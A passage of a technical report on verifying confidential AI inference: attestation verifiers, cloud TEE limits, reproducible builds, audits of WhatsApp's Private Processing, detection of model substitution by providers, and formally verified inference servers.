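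Independent developers have written verifiers too. *Teep* (2026) is an open-source proxy that runs on the customer's machine and works with Phala, NEAR AI, Venice and others. It performs up to 29 checks, plus 13 more for some gateways, and blocks the request if a required check fails. This adds 200 to 500 ms to the first request. Teep then reuses the result for ten minutes, so a change on the server during that time could go unnoticed.

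Teep skips optional policy checks that the customer has not configured, and several of its software and firmware checks need a list of accepted measurements. Outside software can therefore do the calculations instead of the provider, but somebody still has to decide which policies to set and which measurements to accept. Customers also have to trust Teep's developers or read the code.

The daily registry is useful for comparing providers, but it can't replace a check by the client, because it tests only its own connection once a day and the clinic's prompt may go to a different machine an hour later. Its results from May also suggest that a client requiring every check to pass would often have found no server it could use. Only one of the 22 models listed passed every automated check required for its type of system. Eleven passed none, in some cases because the server timed out or the model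 no longer existed. These failures are evidence that the attestation endpoints are unreliable, but not that anyone read prompts.

### What the large clouds let customers verify

Providers often rent machines from a cloud company, which may limit what any verifier can check. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) reviews confidential computing at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest clouds. It assumes, as TEE designs usually do, that customers should have to trust the hardware manufacturer but not the cloud company.

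Their criteria cover three areas. Under identity, they asked which hardware key signs the evidence, and whether customers can tell their own virtual machine from an impostor. Under measurements, they asked what the evidence covers at startup and later, and whether customers can reproduce the values. For the trusted computing base, they asked which components customers can verify or choose and which they must simply trust. They applied these criteria to five products:

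| Product | What customers could check | What the cloud company controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Azure virtual machines, AMD | Startup measurements, through a virtual TPM | Closed-source firmware, the virtual TPM and access to the hardware report |
| Azure containers, AMD | Hardware reports that include the customer's container policy | The closed-source system that enforces the policy |
| Amazon virtual machines, AMD | Firmware, which customers can rebuild from source | The operating-system image, which Amazon modifies and the report does not measure |
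| Google virtual machines, AMD | Firmware hash, against Google's own value | Closed-source firmware; the report does not measure the operating system |
| Google virtual machines, Intel | Firmware hash, and measurements of the operating system | The closed-source firmware that records those measurements |

None of the five let customers verify the whole trusted computing base. With Amazon's product, the check was correct but covered too little. Customers could rebuild the firmware and get exactly the measurement in the report. But Amazon processed their operating-system image with a closed-source tool before starting it. The report would have looked the same whatever that tool had done, and customers could not export the processed image.

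Only Google's Intel machines had measurements detailed enough to identify a particular virtual machine. Even on those machines, customers had to trust Google's firmware to record the operating system accurately. Microsoft offers a verification service, which runs in an attested SGX enclave. Its source code was closed, so customers could only compare its measurement with a value from Microsoft.

The findings on Azure are relevant to Cohere because its documentation describes its AMD machines as Azure virtual machines. According to Cohere, the hardware's launch measurement on these machines identifies Microsoft's paravisor, a software layer inside the virtual machine that runs the virtual TPM. The virtual TPM signs measurements of the kernel, the container policy and the rest of Cohere's software. Cohere's customers therefore rely on Microsoft's code for evidence about Cohere's code. Eisoldt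 and colleagues found that the paravisor in use was closed source, although Microsoft was developing an open version.

They also found that Azure obtained the hardware report once, at startup, and stored it, and that customers could not add a nonce. If that is still true, the virtual TPM must be answering the proxy's nonce, and the customer also relies on Microsoft for freshness. The check still helps a customer who mainly worries about the AI provider, because Cohere's staff would have to get past software that another company controls. But Cohere says customers trust hardware, an independent verifier and source code they can inspect, which leaves out the paravisor.

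Eisoldt and colleagues go too far when they write that these products are, strictly speaking, superfluous if customers still have to trust the cloud company. A confidential virtual machine still protects memory from an attacker who has taken over the hypervisor but cannot change the approved firmware. The researchers themselves mention groups of companies that want to protect data from one another and accept the cloud as a neutral party. Their objection does apply to customers who bought the product to keep their data from the cloud company, such as the German health services they describe, whose rules require the operator to be technically unable to access certain data.

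The review describes the clouds in early 2025. It leaves out Azure's Intel machines, which were still in preview, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which rely on Amazon alone. The review suggests several reasons why the clouds keep control, including laws that can compel them to disclose data and the practical difficulty of letting customers supply their own firmware.

### TrustMee: evidence that names its own checking code

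The differences between clouds also make verifiers harder to write. Azure wraps AMD and Intel evidence in TPM data, while Google and Amazon let customers get the hardware report directly. Suzaki's *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* provides example code for the various combinations to help developers avoid common pitfalls. Trustee, a widely used open-source verifier, has 11 modules for different platforms. These modules run with the verifier's full privileges, so a bug in the code that reads one platform's evidence can compromise the checks for all of them.

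Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, propose that the evidence should identify the program needed to check it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The attested machine sends its evidence with an identifier for a checking program, or with the program itself.
2. The verifier calculates the program's hash and, if the program is signed, identifies the signer.
3. It runs the program in a WebAssembly sandbox, an isolated environment with limited computing time and access to the network only for approved signers.
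4. It compares the program's findings, hash and signer with a policy, then signs the result.

The policy in step 4 is meant to stop a dishonest machine from sending a program that approves everything. It accepts only particular programs or signers, such as Intel for TDX evidence, and the verifier must choose it without relying on anything the program reports. A fake program can still run, but its result won't satisfy the policy. The customer also learns which program did the checking, information that a verification service normally does not reveal.

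The researchers extended Trustee with programs that check evidence from AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX, and measured each program 50 times. With everything already loaded, TrustMee checked TDX evidence 3.3% faster than Trustee's own module and SGX evidence 6.7% faster, because it replaced Intel's library with a more efficient one. TrustMee took about three times as long as that more efficient library took outside the sandbox.

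Verifying AMD evidence took 3.67 times as long as with Trustee's module. When the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox, this fell to 1.47 times, less than 3 ms longer than with Trustee's module. The first use of a program also requires compiling it, which took 0.51 seconds for AMD and 0.27 seconds for TDX. These delays are small compared with the two seconds OpenPcc needed to collect and verify its evidence.

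TrustMee can also help developers judge what a machine is allowed to run. Confidential containers use a policy that lists which images and commands the host may run, but Trustee gives the customer only the policy's hash. A TrustMee program can read the policy and report the permitted images, commands and debugging options. This makes it easier for a developer to refuse a machine that permits debugging commands. Cohere's servers use the same type of policy, so TrustMee could make their evidence easier to understand, although Cohere has not announced plans to adopt it.

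TrustMee does not establish whether an approved checking program is correct. If a program like Phala's private-ai-verifier, which ignored signatures, had an approved signer, TrustMee would accept its results. A policy that approves a signer also accepts old versions of that signer's programs, including any with known flaws, unless their signatures have expired or the verifier checks for revocation. The sandbox also has to be secure, and the compiler it uses has had two published flaws that could have let a program escape.

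Sadri Sinaki and colleagues also leave open how customers should decide which signers to approve. If the clinic software company approves checking programs signed by its AI provider, it relies on the provider's code, as it would with the provider's library. If it approves only those signed by Intel and AMD, it has a more independent check of the hardware, but still needs someone to tell it which model server to accept.

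## Matching a measurement to source code: a study of 115 projects

The clinic software company's client can confirm that its provider's server started software with the measurement 9f3a. Somebody has to read the software's source code, the text that programmers write, to find out whether it logs patient notes. But the hardware measures the binary, the file that a compiler and other build tools produce from that text. A reviewer therefore has to read the source, build it, and check that the result hashes to 9f3a.

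This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who builds the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. If the provider keeps its code secret, the client gets the reference value from the provider too. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the client then knows only that "something with this digest" is running. If the provider publishes the binary without the source, anyone can calculate the hash, but they have to look for hidden logging in machine code, which is much harder to read than source code.

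### How a harmless difference changes the hash

Suppose the provider publishes its server's source code and builds it on Monday. The program shows its build time on a status page, so the compiler writes the time into the binary. The build instructions also request the latest version of a small library, whose developers release an update on Wednesday that corrects a spelling mistake in an error message. A reviewer builds the same source on Thursday:

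| | Provider's build | Reviewer's build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server source code | Version 51 | Version 51 |
| Build time in the binary | Monday, 09:00:00 | Thursday, 14:30:12 |
| Library | 2.4.1 | 2.4.2 |
| Answer to the same prompt | Identical | Identical |
| Measurement | 9f3a | c07e |

Either difference alone would have changed the whole measurement. The reviewer cannot tell from the two hashes whether the cause was a timestamp or code that logs prompts.

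The provider can prevent this by fixing the recorded time and pinning each dependency, which means specifying the exact file by its hash. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) relies on pinning in a protocol where each program rebuilds the other's software to calculate the measurement it should expect. Some differences are harder to remove. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phone software that contains a signed component. Many signature methods need a random number for each signature, and making that number predictable can expose the private key.

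### How the researchers chose and tested the projects

*They don't care about this*, published in September 2026, is the first systematic study of how often people can rebuild TEE software and get the same measurement. The researchers started with 232 applications from a public list of open-source SGX projects and 35 products from the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They kept software that runs in a TEE or contributes to what runs there, and marketplace products that customers can buy without first contacting the seller. Projects also had to be active, meaning they had changed since January 2020, had not been archived by the end of 2025 and carried no warning against production use.

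That left 115 projects: 95 for SGX, 15 for AMD SEV-SNP, three for Intel TDX and two that didn't specify the technology. An application that supports several technologies counts once for each.

To be tested, a project had to offer source code, build instructions, and either a published measurement or a release binary to compare the result with. Only 27 projects qualified. The researchers built the latest release of each by following its documentation, extracted the measurement and compared it with the developers' version. If the build failed or the measurements differed, they asked the developers for help and tried again.

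| Result | Projects | Share of 115 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code, but nothing to compare a build with | 59 | 51% |
| Neither source code nor a reference | 22 | 19% |
| Reference, but no source code | 7 | 6% |
| Tested and failed, cause unknown | 11 | 10% |
| Tested and failed, cause known | 6 | 5% |
| Matched with the developers' help | 3 | 3% |
| Matched using public documentation alone | 7 | 6% |

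The study reports as its main figure that 91% of projects were not reproducible. This counts the 105 projects that still had no match after the developers supplied more information. Before that, the figure was 108, or 94%. Most of the 105 were never tested. Of the 27 projects the researchers could test, 17 (63%) failed.

Customers may be able to check some of the 59 projects that have source code but no reference value. If a project runs as a live service, its attestation report contains a measurement, which a customer could compare with the measurement of a rebuilt binary. The researchers counted these projects as unreproducible without trying to build them. Still, the projects are as unhelpful as the study suggests for a developer who wants to rely on published reference values.

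### Why the rebuilt software did not match

Twenty of the 27 tested projects failed at first, and the researchers found the cause for nine of them:

- Four had incomplete build instructions. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, for example, matched once its developers revealed the folder in which their build server compiles it. Two others matched after similar help. The developers of the fourth, Ternoa, no longer knew all its dependencies themselves.
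- Two create a new certificate during every build, and the measurement includes it.
- Two could not be compiled because a dependency was no longer available.
- One, the SGX version of Secret Network, includes a signature made with a key that its developers keep private.

The developers of the other 11 didn't reply. The researchers examined two of these projects more closely. For MobileCoin, they ruled out timestamps, folder names, the file system and randomness in the compiler without finding the cause. The measurement of Mystikos changed with the folder and the file system but still didn't match after they restored the original folder name. None of the nine known causes was a timestamp, although developers often mention timestamps as a problem.

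Projects were more often reproducible if they used Nix, Bazel or Yocto, which require developers to state exactly what goes into a build. Among the 84 non-academic projects, three of the seven that used these tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that specified no build system. If build tools and reproducibility were unrelated, a pattern this uneven would arise only about 1.2% of the time. But teams that already care about reproducibility are more likely to choose such tools, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

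The researchers also conclude that the problem does not depend on the type of TEE, because the differences between SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence, since four of the 14 non-academic SEV-SNP projects succeeded and there were only three TDX projects to test. That weakness matters here because most of the AI services in the earlier sections use confidential virtual machines. The study includes Phala, for example, but tested its older SGX blockchain software, not dstack. The 91% is therefore a poor estimate for AI services, although their developers face many of the same obstacles.

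### What 12 SGX developers said

The researchers emailed 62 contributors to SGX projects and interviewed 12, one of them in writing. When asked what reproducibility meant, seven described other people being able to repeat published results, and only three described getting the same binary from the same source. Five connected it with software working as expected. Some gave more than one answer. The others may still have thought about rebuilding software, since "reproducibility" in science usually means repeatable results, and half of the participants held academic positions.

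After the researchers explained their definition, eight participants discussed how much reproducibility matters, and all eight connected it with security. One called it an assumption the whole system depends on. But eight also said it had little or no priority in their projects, and only one treated a build that others couldn't reproduce as a reason to delay a release.

The most common obstacle, which six participants mentioned, was limited control over the build environment. In a large company, another team often runs the build servers, and a developer may not be allowed to change them. Others mentioned dependencies that change, the complexity of SGX and more urgent work, such as getting attestation to work at all. One participant said companies know about the problem but "don't want to invest manpower".

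The effort needed to make builds reproducible can be modest. One participant's project assigned an employee to it for five to six weeks, and another participant estimated that it took 5% to 10% of the development budget over the years. A third believed that confidential virtual machines contain too much software for reproducibility to be feasible. The four SEV-SNP projects that matched are evidence against this. So is the Debian operating system, which produced its first fully reproducible image after twelve years of work, according to Hugenroth and colleagues.

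Participants did not expect many customers to check. One thought a few people would rebuild the software but most would prefer to trust a service or a published value. The participant who treated reproducibility as a priority said customers like the idea until they learn what verification involves, and then decide that a "checkbox" is enough. The researchers expect a few skilled users to publish the measurements they have confirmed for everyone else to use, which means other customers have to trust those users.

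Twelve interviews can reveal reasons a survey might have missed, but they cannot show how common each reason is. The participants maintained open-source SGX software, agreed to talk about reproducibility and, as far as the study reports, mostly did not work on AI services. Their comments about customers are also second-hand. A company that sells private inference may have more reason to invest in reproducible builds, because its customers pay for a guarantee that depends on those builds.

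### Substitutes for rebuilding

Rebuilding is too slow to do before every connection, even when it works. Providers can offer other evidence, but each kind requires customers to trust someone else:

| Evidence | What it proves | Whom the customer has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent rebuild | The running binary came from this source code | Whoever rebuilt it |
| Signed provenance | A build service states that it made this binary from this source code | The build service |
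| Attested build | Known build software in a TEE made this binary from this source code | The chip manufacturer, the build software and whoever guards the machine |
| Human audit | Experts examined one version and reported what they found | The auditors, and whoever connects that version to the running binary |
| Attested audit | A known program examined this source code and produced this result | The chip manufacturer, the checking program and whoever guards the machine |

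The first three connect a binary to source code but don't show that the code is safe.

Provenance is a record of where a binary came from. GitHub's *Artifact Attestations public beta* (2024) introduced a feature that signs this record for software built on GitHub's servers. According to slides from another FOSDEM talk, the record includes the code repository, the exact version and the build procedure, but a signature does not mean the software is secure.

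Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, uses this approach. GitHub builds Tinfoil's software and publishes the expected measurement in a transparency log, and Tinfoil's client library compares that value with the attestation report on every connection. The company acknowledges that the log does not prove that the binary matches the source, so it also makes its virtual machine image reproducible for auditors. This combination is sensible because one successful rebuild can confirm a value that thousands of clients then check automatically. But a client that specifies only Tinfoil's repository will also accept later releases, including any that nobody outside the company has reviewed. Customers can avoid this by pinning one release.

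Provenance fails if an attacker controls the build service, because the compromised service could sign a false record. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers added code on the company's build server without changing the source repository.

Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the build inside a TEE, which then signs the hashes of the source code and the binary. Their prototype built large programs such as the Clang compiler without changes to the source. Builds took 42 seconds longer to start and about 14% longer to run, or up to 68% longer with stricter isolation. The method also works for closed source code, but customers need to know that the build software is genuine. *Kettle* (2026), a related system, has a verifier rebuild that software from public source. Developers then need to make only the build system reproducible, not every program it produces.

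### Audits of code the customer cannot rebuild

Meta hired outside auditors for WhatsApp's Private Processing. The security firm NCC Group (2025) warned that the code it reviewed might differ from the code at launch, and its review excluded the software's many dependencies. An audit report therefore provides little information about a running server unless something connects the audited version to the server's measurement.

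Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates the lack of reproducible images as a high-severity problem. An engineer compiled the bootloader by hand and stored it on an internal server. According to the report, a malicious engineer could replace it with a version that checked only the first 4 bytes of the operating-system kernel's hash instead of all 32. Finding a malicious kernel whose hash starts with the same 4 bytes takes about 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts, which is feasible. The altered bootloader would behave normally in tests, and Meta would publish its measurement in the transparency log as part of an approved update.

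Meta accepted the risk that malicious code might get into a release as long as someone was likely to discover it eventually. Trail of Bits concluded that a single engineer could have added code that even Meta's security staff would probably never find. Meta has since introduced automatic builds with provenance checks and says it is working towards reproducibility. The new builds make it harder for an engineer to act alone, but outsiders still depend on Meta's build system.

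Imamura suggests having a program do the audit inside a TEE, so that the provider doesn't have to show its code to anyone. The TEE signs a certificate containing the source code's hash, the audit settings and the result. A second certificate, from an attested build, contains the same source hash and the binary's measurement. If *s* is the source hash, *m* the measurement and *v* the audit result, the client has

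(*s*, *v*) from the audit, (*s*, *m*) from the build, and *m* from the running server.

The client can therefore connect *v* to the running server without seeing the code. Both certificates must also specify the same build settings.

The prototype covers only the audit certificate. It runs Bandit, a program that looks for common security mistakes, on a Python script in SGX. A clean result would not show that a model server never logs prompts, since logging is a normal function, not a coding mistake. The provider could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify which audits they require. Imamura also recommends that a neutral party host the machines, because someone with physical access could use TEE.fail to forge the certificates.

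### Model weights

Weights are harder to verify than code. A provider can hash the weights file, but a company that makes money from a closed model will not publish the file for others to check against the hash. Even if it did, nobody could predict the model's answers by reading billions of numbers.

For an open-weight model, a hash is more useful because customers can get the weights themselves. Tinfoil stores weights on read-only disks, separately from the software measured at startup, and checks them against expected hashes in the signed release. A customer who rebuilds the same disk image from the public weights can confirm that its hash matches the one in the release.

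Meta records hashes of its private weights and prompts in a transparency log and lets hired reviewers inspect the files under a confidentiality agreement. Trail of Bits found that the hash covered the files' contents and their order but not their names. For two files with contents *a* and *b*, it was

H(H(*a*) ‖ H(*b*)).

A malicious engineer could therefore include a harmful file under a name that the system ignores, and reviewers might not examine it closely. The engineer could later rename the files without changing their order, so that the system loaded the harmful file as the model while the hash stayed the same. Trail of Bits rated the problem low severity, and Meta had not fixed it when the report appeared. Meta replied that these files cannot run unmeasured code and that its access controls make the attack harder.

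In another, simpler fault, the server checked the weights against the log but started even if the check failed, and users could not tell. Meta fixed this.

Imamura's method could also apply to closed weights. An auditing program in a TEE would test the model and sign the score together with a hash of the weights. An open-source model server would then hash the weights it loads and include that hash in its attestation evidence. The clinic software company could compare the two hashes to confirm that the server had loaded the tested weights, without receiving the weights itself.

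## Whether the promised model answered: an audit of six attested inference systems

A customer who pays for a large language model usually can't tell whether that model produced the answer. To save memory and computing time, the provider could run a smaller model or a quantized version of the right one, which stores the weights with less precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises Llama 3.1 405B but runs the 70B version.

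A provider may switch models without intending to cheat, for example by moving requests to a less busy variant. But if the clinic software company has tested the larger model on patient notes and found that it rarely confuses two drugs, that result doesn't apply to a smaller model it never tested. Attestation identifies the software on the server, but Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois audited six attested inference systems and found that the checks could pass even with the wrong model.

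### Testing the answers alone

Without attestation, a customer can compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. This works best when the weights are public, because a customer of a closed model has no independent copy to compare against.

In one of several such tests, Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version, using 10,000 training texts from each version of four models. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same type of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in distinguishing unrelated models and about 80% in distinguishing larger and smaller models of one family. This type of classifier can therefore detect that a different model was substituted, but not that the promised model was quantized.

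Asking the model what it is works no better. The models gave their family name, such as Gemma, but correctly stated their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to claim another identity. When the researchers told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, the models generally said they were, although some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

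A more careful test, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares two collections of answers. Let *k* be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test calculates

MMD² = (average *k* within the provider's answers) + (average *k* within the reference answers) − 2 × (average *k* between the collections).

If the same model wrote both collections, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If answers match in 12 positions on average within each collection but only 10 between them, the result is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To check whether 4 is unusually large, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the collections and recalculates.

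According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that a third of the Llama endpoints they audited deviated from the reference weights. A software bug can also change the answers, so this doesn't show that a third of providers were cheating. The test also misses some substitutions. Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, the false-alarm rate they had allowed.

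The test was better at detecting quantization in larger models, but a dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by replacing only some answers. If the provider uses the real model with probability *p*, MMD² falls to (1 − *p*)² of its value under full replacement. Replacing one answer in five therefore leaves only 4% of that value.

Providers can also recognise common test prompts and send those to the promised model, while a cheaper one answers all other prompts. This could also defeat the method in *One Token Is Enough* if the provider knew which prompts the auditor used. That method identifies models by patterns in their one-token answers, such as which numbers they give most often when asked for a random one.

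### Tests that need more information

Some services return the log probability that the model assigned to each token. An auditor with the same weights can calculate what these numbers should be, so they are stronger evidence than text. But of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues compared in March 2025, four returned no log probabilities and two returned them for only one token.

Honest servers can produce slightly different numbers because rounding depends on the software and hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an inspector can repeat the calculation to the last bit, even on a different type of NVIDIA GPU, if the provider records the right details and its software avoids certain parallel operations. The rounding errors are then evidence of which software and hardware produced the answer.

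*FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that re-running an answer requires the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed. A customer of a closed model never has all of these, so this method suits an inspector with access to the provider's systems.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit that keeps the weights secret from the auditor. It assumes that the provider wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. If every check of a falsified answer succeeds, 44 random checks are enough for a 99% chance of catching such a provider, because

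1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99.

Catching a provider that cheats on 1% of requests would take 459 checks. A provider that gives a cheaper model to only one small customer could be cheating on far less than 1% of requests.

Cai and colleagues turn to TEEs because customers can't reliably infer the weights and software from a model's output text, and a provider can use TEEs to supply evidence about both. TEEs also need much less computing time than a cryptographic proof of the whole calculation. However, the provider has to agree to use them.

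### How the checks could pass with the wrong model

*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) summarises an audit by Kang's group, *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, which found nine recurring classes of failure in the six systems. The summary's examples are a model mismatch, unchecked generation settings, and missing evidence that the processor and GPU took part in the same inference. In these cases, successful verification did not establish that the service had performed the computation the user approved. This is evidence that a provider could run a different computation unnoticed, but not that any provider did.

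Such failures are possible because a measurement identifies a program, and an answer depends on more than the program. Let *f* be the server software, *x* the prompt, *w* the weights, *s* the generation settings and *c* the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model. The answer is

*y* = *f*(*x*, *w*, *s*, *c*).

The launch measurement is evidence about *f*. If the software reads the weights, settings and system prompt from unmeasured files, the provider can change all three without changing the measurement, 9f3a.

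In defining attested inference, Ansari misses this distinction and assumes that a third party can confirm that a specific model produced a given output. The audit shows that a system can run in a TEE and pass verification without meeting that definition.

Suppose the clinic's provider keeps a 70B model and an 8B model on the same disk, and a settings file determines which one the server loads. The client requests the 70B model, but the server loads the 8B model and copies the name "70B" from the request into its response. The attestation report is still valid because the server software is the approved version.

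The client could detect this by comparing a hash of the loaded weights with a trusted one (see the previous section). Phala's *TEEs Secured by Ethereum* describes responses signed inside the TEE, from which a client can learn a model hash. But the hash has to stay accurate while the server runs. NEAR AI's model server, for example, had a route for replacing the weights, and a hash calculated at startup would not have matched weights loaded later.

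**Unchecked generation settings.** Generation settings include the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length. A provider running the right weights could still save money by giving a reasoning model fewer tokens to reason with before it answers. To detect this, the client would need evidence of the settings the server used and would have to compare them with the ones it requested.

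The section on dual attestation explains how to show that the processor and GPU are in the same machine, but this doesn't show which chip handled the prompt. A server could run the prompt on a second, unattested GPU, or forward it to another computer, and use the attested GPU only to produce reports.

One possible remedy is to have the processor's TEE check the GPU's results. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) applies this to attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. The TEE accepts rounding differences up to twice the largest seen in normal runs. This check links the processor to the calculation behind a particular answer, although a false result within the tolerance would pass.

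Trail of Bits found the same type of weakness when it audited WhatsApp's attested AI system. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the firm warns that any unmeasured input or missing validation can become a vulnerability. Meta patched the vulnerabilities that had compromised WhatsApp's privacy model.

In services with several machines, verification can also stop short of the one that runs the model. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) traces a prompt through Venice, from a gateway that Phala operates to an inference router and then to the GPU machine that runs the model. Bednar verified the chain only as far as the router. The gateway also ran a development version of dstack and built its code at startup, using files kept from earlier runs, instead of starting a fixed program that the hardware had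 measured.

### Evidence for a single answer

To know which model answered, and how, the clinic software company would need evidence about each of these:

| What the evidence must cover | What the provider could do otherwise | What the client compares it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Run a smaller or quantized model | A hash from the model's developer or from whoever tested it |
| Generation settings | Shorten the answer or the reasoning before it | The settings it requested |
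| System prompt | Add hidden instructions | A published text or its hash |
| Serving code | Misreport everything else in this table | A reference value for reviewed software |
| Input | Shorten or alter the prompt | The prompt it sent |
| Output | Replace the answer | The answer it received |

The server could hash everything except the code together with the client's nonce *n* and sign the result:

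*σ* = Sign(H(*n* ‖ H(*w*) ‖ H(*s*) ‖ H(*c*) ‖ H(*x*) ‖ H(*y*))).

The serving code creates the signing key inside the TEE, and the attestation report contains the public key and the code's measurement. One report can then support thousands of signed answers. *KNOX* (2026), a design for checking AI systems against regulations, similarly creates a signing key at startup and has the hardware certify it once. Each later record needs only an ordinary signature, so the server avoids the delay of producing a new report.

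*KNOX* also covers tasks that use several models, such as one to plan, one to carry out the plan, and one to judge the result. The verifier checks each model's weights hash against that of the model the provider claims to have used. It treats a missing step or an incorrect measurement as tampering.

*FlashProve-Next* objects to signed receipts because they come from "the party whose cheating we want to detect". The objection is a good one if the provider holds the signing key. If the key exists only inside a TEE, the provider can't sign whatever it likes, but the receipt is only as reliable as the code that fills it in. Code that copies the weights hash from a settings file, instead of computing it from the weights, will sign a false hash if the file contains one.

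A receipt can also cover too little. *AEX* (2026) presents a way to sign the link between a request and its output, which can reveal a reseller that rewrites either one. The paper states that the signature doesn't prove which weights or hardware the provider used, or that there were no hidden prompts.

Labels from the provider are even weaker evidence of which model answered. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found cases in which different models had the same "system fingerprint", a label that is supposed to identify the configuration behind a response. It proposes that a server in a TEE commit to its weights and serving configuration at startup, so that any change to them produces a different report. The paper warns that this doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

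*Referential Security* argues that the approach is difficult at commercial scale because AI systems lack the key-management infrastructure it needs. Ansari instead blames vendors' product decisions and says vendors could adapt existing technology. Phala, NEAR AI and Tinfoil already sell attested inference, which supports Ansari's view of the basic technology. But the failures Kang's group found suggest that verifying individual answers will take more than moving existing servers into TEEs.

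### Proving the calculation without a TEE

A provider can also prove which model answered without a TEE. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November. The provider first commits to a model's weights. For each answer, it can produce a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that the committed model generated the answer. A customer can check the proof without trusting Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.

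Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve generated proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens per second on one H100. The overhead is still high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times. *FlashProve-Next* gives a similar range, 71 to 93 times the GPU time that an ordinary server needs to process the same text in one pass. At that rate, proving an hour of GPU work takes about three to four days of GPU time.

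A provider could reduce the added computation by proving only a random sample of its answers. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to 9% to the same measure of GPU time. For sampling to deter cheating, the provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones to prove.

FlashProve also proves the calculation for an integer version of the model, whereas commercial servers normally use floating-point numbers, which round differently. The two versions can give different outputs on long texts or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. When that happens, an honest provider can't produce a proof for the answer it gave.

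The commitment shows which weights the provider used, but not whether they are the ones somebody tested for safety or accuracy. FlashProve also doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, so the clinic software company could receive a valid proof that the right model answered while the provider kept a copy of the patient notes.

### Verity and Bastion

Approved software could still log the prompt even if there were complete evidence for every row of the table above. Kang cites a disclosure by Notion, a workplace software company, that Fireworks AI had retained data despite a contractual commitment to zero data retention.

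Formal verification can rule out such behaviour. The developers state a property precisely and prove that the program has it in every execution their mathematical model covers, whereas a human auditor can overlook a rare sequence of events. Imamura describes an early form called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that the customer's computer can check. The customer needs the program to check the proof, so the method doesn't suit providers that keep their code secret.

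Kang's group applied formal verification to two small inference systems, under the joint name Confine. Verity is a service designed for verification that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its main theorem has two parts:

- A successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model.
- The response returns only through the encrypted channel of the client that made the request.

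The first part addresses leaks between customers. Suppose Alice sends a medical record and Bob then uses the same server. If the server reuses a KV cache that still contains Alice's data, her record could affect Bob's answer, even though the program reads only memory it may use. Let *R* be the response, *x* Bob's request, *w* the approved weights, and *m* and *m*′ any two states that earlier customers might have left in memory. The theorem requires

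*R*(*x*, *w*, *m*) = *R*(*x*, *w*, *m*′).

Bob's answer must be the same whether Alice sent a medical record, a recipe or nothing at all. Verity also verifies that the service performs the model's calculations correctly, and it verifies the controls on how the service starts worker processes and reuses private memory. It therefore addresses both model substitution and privacy.

Bastion, a joint project with the company Intrinsic Technologies, uses llama2.c, a small C program for running Llama 2 models, without changing its code. The theorem is that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program. Because the proof is about the binary, customers don't need to trust the compiler to have preserved these restrictions.

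Bastion's theorem holds for any weights in the Llama-2-7B format, so a provider can switch to another model in that format without a new privacy proof. But the guarantee would also hold if the provider loaded a worse model of the same size, which means it can't be used to detect substitution. The theorem covers the output only as far as the pipe, so the program that receives the output needs its own guarantee against logging it.

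In both designs, customers depend on attestation to show that the server is running the verified program. If an attacker has forged the attestation report with a stolen Intel key, the theorem may be correct but apply to a program the server isn't running. Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches what customers mean by ZDR. For example, a ban on writing files would not be enough if the program could send prompts over a network.

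Commercial model servers are much harder to verify, partly because their models are larger. Llama 4 Maverick has more than 600 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B. A server such as SGLang also processes many customers' requests together, uses GPUs whose software is partly closed, and has control routes for administrators. Each new version that changes the relevant code may require more proof work.

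A developer could instead try to isolate prompt handling in a small part of the server and prove properties of that part. Anthropic's 2025 sketch took a similar approach with its small loader for decrypted data, although the AI chip would still have to process the data correctly. Even an unfinished proof could be useful for a server like NEAR AI's. Anyone trying to prove that SGLang could send prompts only to the right customer would have had to deal with the route that turned incoming data into running code.

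## Attested safety tests and guardrails: what they show about model behaviour

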